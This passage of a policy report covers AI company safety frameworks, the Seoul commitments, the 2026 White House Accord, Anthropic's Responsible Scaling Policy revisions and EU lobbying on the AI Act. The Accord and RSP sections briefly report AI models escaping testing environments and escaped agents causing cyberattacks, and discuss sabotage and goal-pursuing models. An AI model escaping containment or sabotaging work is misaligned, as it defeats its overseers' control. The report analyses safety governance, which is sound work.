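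|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| 4 that joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to keep the promise. That count is correct if neither IBM's nor Samsung's document qualifies. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

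Some of the eight have a partial defence, because the commitments concern only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Samsung could say that a model small enough for a phone is far less capable than that. But every signatory promised to publish a framework by the summit, and a company with no frontier models could have published a single page saying it had none.

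METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve that December. Companies that had missed the summit deadline faced no new deadline and no penalty, and none of them published a framework in those nine months.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter test a week after the summit. It found that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

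### What the published frameworks lacked

The Seoul pledge asked companies to publish frameworks containing certain elements, but several of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025 lacked some of those elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
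| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |

A missing capability threshold does not automatically break the pledge, because companies could base their thresholds on something else, such as an estimate of risk. Missing conditions for stopping are more serious, because the strictest Seoul promise was to neither develop nor deploy a model whose risks the company could not keep below its thresholds. Only six frameworks include conditions for halting both development and release, all from the original sixteen signatories: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026 four of these six had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

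Some frameworks also contained conditions that the Seoul text did not. In February 2025 Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that it might not adopt its own safeguards if other companies did not adopt similar ones. The promises made in Seoul did not depend on what rivals did, although Google's argument was reasonable, since one company's safeguards cannot prevent a disaster that a careless rival makes possible.

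Vague thresholds are also hard to check. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can give novices "meaningful" help in making a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Competent testers could disagree about whether the same results show meaningful help. xAI's framework gave numerical thresholds, which are easier to check, but said only that the company "may" use them.

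Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They accept that the low scores may be natural in such a young field, but conclude that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that some leading companies' frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

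It is harder to establish whether companies follow their safety frameworks than whether they published one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell, and recommends that companies pay independent reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42 had promised such reviews by May 2025. Without them, the number of published frameworks is weak evidence of compliance.

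### Early access for government testers

At the UK's first AI safety summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given this problem. The department replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", and did not address the missing access. The government was praising new pledges when most of the companies had yet to keep the earlier promise it had secured from them. The missing access is weak evidence that the companies meant to break their word, since five months is a short time to agree on security and legal terms.

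By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. Of the sixteen White House signatories, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with sharing information with a government.

### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, although some early reports named Musk's AI company, xAI, instead of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both earlier pledges, did not sign the accord.

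The two-page text calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company must monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that this monitoring works. A board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

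The part about hacking follows the escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a similar incident at Meta. The promise of an outside auditor could fill the largest gap in the earlier pledges if the auditors get enough access and independence. But none of the four layers is a promise to hold back a dangerous model, so the Accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on that point.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord does acknowledge that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

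The original Accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
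| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to say whether the companies are keeping the Accord. The record so far gives some reason to expect them to meet the December deadlines. There are only six companies, most scored relatively well on the White House commitments, and hiring an auditor is a clearer task than "protecting children". Most of the large developers also met the Seoul deadline.

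The later promises are less firm. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. The White House statement it quotes promises "minimum internal standards" without specifying the minimum. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as success and let the public verify it, for example through a report six months later. The new dates make the Accord more precise, but its auditors report to a company's board, and there is no published deadline for telling the public what the auditors find.

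The audits themselves have no deadline either, as Stan points out. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before its auditor finishes examining a single model.

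## How did companies rewrite their own safety frameworks?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but no longer commits to most of the stronger ones it had planned for more capable models, unless it has a clear lead or its rivals adopt them too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, concluded in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause.

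Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the easiest to follow because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. It had published nine versions by July 2026.

### The original rule

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, applies to a model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. It requires filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights.

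In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards weren't ready in time, a passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need, so for those levels it had promised to pause until it met requirements it had not yet written.

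The rule worked at least once. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its newest model had crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic says the policy had pushed it to develop better filters.

### Nine versions in three years

The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
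|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less specific tests at longer intervals; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment removed; Risk Reports and Safety Roadmap added |
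| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees can demand outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons redefined |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports |

Some early changes followed lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged several cases in which it had not followed the letter of its first policy, and its page of updates still lists them (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and version 2.0 extended the limit from three months to six. In one area it had not designed its tests to leave the required sixfold margin in computing power before a threshold, and version 2.0 replaced that margin with informal estimates.

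Anthropic argued that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but each time the company changed the rule to fit its practice.

Version 2.0 also widened an escape clause. Originally, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under version 2.0, it might lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance think tank GovAI, trace this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle long before 2026.

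### The security edit of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote that determined which attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards eight days later, on 22 May.

The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. For example, the standard no longer covers an engineer of average skill whom a foreign intelligence service blackmails into copying the model's weights.

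Anthropic said the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting access to an unfiltered model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets around the filters, than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This argument about probabilities is reasonable, but a single theft could be enough to give many people access to an unfiltered model.

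Anthropic exempted itself from part of a requirement days before it had to meet it. This shows that a fixed requirement offers little protection when the company that must meet it can change it a week before the deadline. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's security would have failed the old standard, and the company did log the change publicly.

### What version 3.0 changed

The next table compares version 2.2, as Williams and Freund describe it, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

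| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Promise to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Security against theft by governments | Planned as a company commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research | Lower threshold: model can do an entry-level researcher's job. Higher threshold: model dramatically speeds up progress | Only the higher threshold |
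| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | New category |
| Overall risk assessment | None required | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for higher levels | Public list of non-binding goals |

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

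Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most worrying case, in which several companies reach this level at about the same time and at least one is careless. "Highly capable" also refers only to the AI research threshold, so a model's ability to help design a new biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise. Anthropic does commit to protecting such a model at least as well as ASL-3 requires, but Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet that standard.

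Version 3.0 also dropped the lower AI research threshold, at a convenient time for Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Dropping the threshold ended that obligation, though the public lost less than this suggests, because Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

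In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. No earlier version of the framework required this. If the argument relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who help choose the board. Outside review is compulsory only if a model is highly capable and the public report omits important information.

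The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself. Anthropic states that they are not hard commitments, but it has met some of them. One goal was to find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated system had achieved this almost three months ahead of schedule (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

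### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic kept adjusting the one AI research threshold that remained. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In Version 3.1, Anthropic chose the pace of progress. That is harder to meet, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

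Since version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It can be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or progress can double, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. As an example, suppose developers normally increase computing power threefold in a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

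normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in one year

Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant because other sources of progress are slowing.

In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This resembles the second route, but METR's estimate covers a narrower set of abilities. Anthropic also compares progress with periods before AI contributed significantly to research, and a year earlier may not qualify. The estimate therefore doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed, which Anthropic itself decides.

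Version 3.3 raised one part of the weapons threshold and lowered another. Previously, a model had to "significantly help" a team make a novel weapon with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now it must be able to substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, a higher bar, but the weapon need only threaten damage comparable to COVID-19.

Other edits changed who can check Anthropic. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 guaranteed the fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely. It also required the company to disclose every redaction in the public version.

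None of these versions has a separate threshold for cyberattacks, the kind of harm that escaped AI agents caused in the summer of 2026. The category for misaligned systems covers that risk only where an AI system could make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models or influence the other developers. A promise to pause regardless of what others do could make the world less safe.

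The argument is coherent, but it assumes that rivals would probably continue, that Anthropic's presence at the frontier does more good than the competition it adds does harm, and that a pause would have little effect on governments. Williams and Freund doubt the last assumption, because a leading company that stopped work at great cost would send a credible warning and might prompt other companies or lawmakers to act. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation that it conceded in February "has not yet arisen".

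A second reason concerns honesty. If crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very burdensome safeguards, a company has an incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop. But the company applied ASL-3 in 2025 despite being unsure that it had to, so a strict rule did not prevent caution when the burden was moderate. The higher levels would have been far more burdensome, and the incentive to avoid them could well have been stronger.

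Anthropic also argued that it couldn't meet some of the higher requirements alone. The research institute RAND has said that the security needed against the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but found that US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

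### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, then warmed to it. They compare three options Anthropic had: keeping its promise to pause and following through, keeping the promise but using the escape clause when the time came, or openly dropping the promise and offering something else. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also value the Risk Reports, especially for models that the public cannot use.

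But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic used to default to strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless, but now it defaults to weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation than it has.

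Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might if other developers did not follow. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's own staff gave them that impression. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of Anthropic, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. In Mowshowitz's view, people relied on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there, so the company benefited from a promise it then withdrew.

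The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and says almost nobody wanted it to pause merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". They still disagree about whether Anthropic should face consequences for having made the promise.

Anthropic did not break the letter of its policy, which allowed for revisions, but its critics have the better argument about trust. A promise to pause is useful to other people only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before facing that situation. People deciding how much to rely on the commitments in version 3.4 have good reason to consider that withdrawal.

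### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other large developers also made their safeguards depend on their rivals, in different ways. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and may now lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must disclose the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its requirements in response to a careless rival, though OpenAI makes the comparison itself.

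Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, provided for pausing a model's development or deployment, or adding other precautions, if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2025, the company added the condition that rivals adopt similar safeguards. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because rivals' inaction alone could trigger it.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent by other means. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that its model did not cross the threshold if another company's model already gave a terrorist the same help.

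The companies also changed which risks they cover. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks that can trigger safeguards under its framework, leaving it to the company's ordinary usage rules, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. By July 2026 Meta had added provisions on loss of control. Coverage has therefore shrunk in some areas and grown in others, but the companies have all moved in the same direction on pausing, with each leaving itself a way to continue if others do.

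### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute published its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using mainly public documents, research and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of them completed.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2026), reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

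| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and the panel includes researchers such as Stuart Russell who have long warned of catastrophe. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalises open models, for which each customer can build its own safety controls.

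These objections affect the grades more than the finding on pauses, because readers can check that finding against the companies' own texts. The finding is clearly right about Anthropic. For the other three companies, "weakened or voided" covers smaller changes, and how serious they look depends on how firm the earlier promises were. Anthropic received the best grade for its framework five months after deleting its pause commitment, so the reviewers evidently gave considerable weight to other things.

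### Pausing without a promise

Two of the four companies held back models in 2026 anyway. After the Hugging Face hack that summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also postponed some releases until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces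 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% that day, which suggests that investors did not mind, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. The delay is some evidence against the prediction that competition would make any voluntary pause impossible. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) still called the company's standards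 "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Under the pause commitment that Anthropic gave up in February, outsiders could have asked whether the company had met its stated conditions for resuming. Under the delay, Anthropic will resume when it is satisfied with its own progress, and it can shorten the delay if a rival pulls ahead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation to slow AI development, though he still calls stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable". One option he favours would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic wrote a similar rule for itself in 2023, but this one would also bind its competitors. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to help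 build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

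## How much did industry lobbying change the rules?

Industry lobbying probably helped persuade the European Commission to reopen the AI Act in 2025, and the Commission's proposal gave companies much of what they had asked for. Lobbying explains less of the final law, because Parliament and the Council reversed some of those changes, kept the duties for general-purpose AI models on schedule and added new bans.

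If lobbying explains why the obligations changed, they would have stayed as adopted without it. This explanation applies to the GDPR and the AI Act but hardly to voluntary commitments, because a company can rewrite its own safety framework without persuading outsiders.

### What would count as evidence

A company can get the rule change it lobbied for even if its lobbying made no difference. If a software company asks for a delay because technical standards are late, and the Commission then proposes one for the same reason, the company may have persuaded the Commission, or both may have reacted to the same problem. The evidence that lobbying mattered is stronger if the change contains an unusual detail that only the company had requested, or if officials reversed their position after hearing from companies and had learned nothing else new.

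Internal documents would be even stronger evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes a court document in which Google described itself as "successful in slowing down and delaying" an earlier EU proposal on online privacy. Lobbyists may exaggerate their successes, but the document is evidence that Google tried to delay the proposal and believed it had. The two campaign groups cite nothing similar about the Digital Omnibus.

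### Money and meetings

The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated these totals from the EU's transparency register, where lobbyists declare their own spending. The 2025 total covers 733 organisations (TechCentral.ie, *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation*, 2025). Ten of them spent €49 million, including €10 million by Meta, the largest spender (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025).

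These sums cover lobbying on every digital law, and other industries were spending more too. Across all sectors, the biggest corporate lobbyists spent about 50% more in 2026 than in 2020, according to Daniel Freund's *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (2026). Freund puts technology lobbying at only €73 million in 2026, but that figure excludes anyone spending less than €1 million a year, so it does not mean spending fell.

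Large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, or about three every working day, according to *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). They lobbied on AI more than any other topic, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Business also has more access than other groups in other policy areas. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Von der Leyen follows industry-dictated shadow roadmap* reports that 40% of the meetings held by commissioners' close advisers were with individual companies and another 29% with business associations.

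Companies presumably expect something in return for this spending, and frequent meetings give them more chances to persuade. But spending and meetings only measure lobbying effort, and we can't use them to determine which articles of a law would have been different without it.

### The campaign for a pause

Companies began asking for a pause months before the Commission proposed one. Meta's entry in the German lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) shows that on 19 May 2025 it sent Germany's digital ministry a paper calling for a pause in implementing the AI Act, and that it sent the same paper to the economics ministry and members of the German parliament over the next four weeks.

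Governments soon took up the idea. Poland suggested a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Around the start of July, dozens of European start-ups, including Synthesia and Lovable, published a letter demanding a pause, BeBeez reports. Days later, 46 executives of large European firms asked for a two-year pause in a better-known letter. They included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily.

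Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* points out that, until then, most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large American technology companies. The letters made the demand harder to dismiss as an American one. They also came from companies with different interests. Mistral sells AI models, while an airline or a carmaker mostly uses AI or builds it into other products.

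The Commission refused to pause the Act. "There is no pause," its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 4 July (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). Opponents of a delay were lobbying too. On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations urged the Commission to carry out and enforce the Act as it stood (EDRi, 2025, *Open letter*). In late October, Kroet reported that the Commission was still not considering a pause. Three weeks later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

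This reversal is some of the best evidence that pressure worked. The standards had already missed their April 2025 deadline when the Commission ruled out a pause in July, so their lateness was not new in November. However, the July refusal may not have reflected everyone's view inside the Commission, since IAPP reports that Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had already been considering some form of delay. And by November companies had less than nine months left to prepare, so unfinished standards were a more urgent problem than in the summer.

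The US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive" regulation. That summer President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules harm American companies, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to work against the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Much of this pressure concerned platforms rather than AI. The Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, which also bind European manufacturers and employers, but did not propose to delay its own power to fine model providers. If US pressure had decided the outcome, the Commission would probably have offered relief on the general-purpose chapter, which covers the large American developers.

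Pressure from member states is harder to classify as lobbying. Governments vote on EU laws in the Council, so a minister who asks for a delay is doing part of a legislator's job. The minister may be repeating a company's request, responding to national officials who are behind schedule, or both. Meta's register entry shows that it asked German ministries for a pause, but not that the request changed their minds.

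### Comparing lobby papers with the proposal

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked for lobbying influence in the text of the November 2025 package. They compared the Commission's wording of eight changes to the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's cookie rules with passages from lobby papers, many of which were public responses to the Commission's consultation. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight changes closely match what large technology companies wanted.

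The Commission's new definition of personal data is one of the closer matches to what industry requested. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, wanted pseudonymised data to stop counting as personal if the recipients "cannot reasonably re-identify individuals". The Commission's wording is different, but under either version the GDPR would not apply to a research company holding coded patient results.

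The Court of Justice's September 2025 judgment could also explain this match. But according to the data protection authorities, part of the proposal went beyond the Court's rulings. The judgment cannot explain that part, so lobbying is a more plausible explanation for it than for the change as a whole.

On the AI Act, the groups compare industry requests with the Commission's proposal on the public registration of systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Dot Europe, another association with large technology members, wrote that such a provider "should not be required to register its system". The Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that required it. A deletion contains no new wording to compare with the request, but there are fewer other explanations for this change, since no court ruling or missing standard made it necessary. However, the Commission was looking for paperwork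 to cut and could have chosen this duty without being lobbied.

On access requests, Google's proposal matches the Commission's less closely than the campaigners suggest. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to support letting companies refuse a request that would take disproportionate effort. The Commission's test depends instead on the person's motive. A driver who wants two pages of records for a pay dispute might be refused under the Commission's test but not under Google's. The German government had also lobbied for the change in its own position paper, which the campaigners call influential.

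For automated decisions, the campaigners themselves conclude that insurers were decisive. Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, wanted the law to allow such decisions with safeguards. Large technology companies would also benefit, for example by automating more content moderation, but the comparison gives less reason to think they caused this change.

Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and want Parliament to reject the package. They link to the papers they quote, so readers can check the quotations. The larger problem is that they started from changes the Commission had made and looked for companies that wanted them, which leaves out the requests the Commission refused. The consultation drew hundreds of responses, so somebody had probably asked for almost any simplification the Commission could have chosen.

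*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) made similar comparisons on a larger scale. It used software to link lobby groups to members of Parliament through the members' speeches and amendments, drawing on 104,996 amendments to 347 laws. This avoids choosing examples by hand, but even a perfect match between a lobby group and a politician could mean that they agreed from the start.

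### What industry asked for and what it got

The table lists seven requests from the lobby papers and the executives' letter, with the outcome of each in December 2026. CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another technology lobby group.

| Request | Who made it | Commission's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year pause for general-purpose and high-risk duties | 46 European executives | Delay for high-risk duties only | 16 or 12 months for high-risk duties; none for general-purpose models |
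| High-risk duties to start at least 12 months after standards are published | DigitalEurope | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with a latest date | Fixed dates, whether or not standards are ready |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | Dot Europe | Accepted | Refused, but with a shorter form |
| Sensitive data for bias checks on all AI systems and models | Google | Accepted, with a looser test | Accepted, with the strict test |
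| Coded data not personal for recipients who can't identify people | DigitalEurope | Accepted | Undecided; the Council rejects the new definition |
| Legitimate interest confirmed as a basis for AI training | CCIA | Accepted | Undecided; the Council supports a version of it |
| Right to refuse access requests that take disproportionate effort | Google | Different ground for refusal | Undecided |

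Companies did better with the Commission than with the two legislatures. The Commission accepted four of these requests largely as made. Three of the requests it accepted fully or partly concerned the high-risk rules and the register. On those, lawmakers did not shorten any of the delays, but they refused to drop registration or to let the start date wait for standards. DigitalEurope's version would have helped companies much more than the law does if standards stay late. For example, if the last standard appears in June 2027, duties for hiring software would start no earlier than June 2028 under DigitalEurope's rule, but they start in December 2027 under the law.

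On 26 March 2026, Meta sent Germany's digital ministry a short paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, that called for pausing the whole AI Act, including the general-purpose and transparency duties, until at least August 2028. Meta got that date only for high-risk AI in products.

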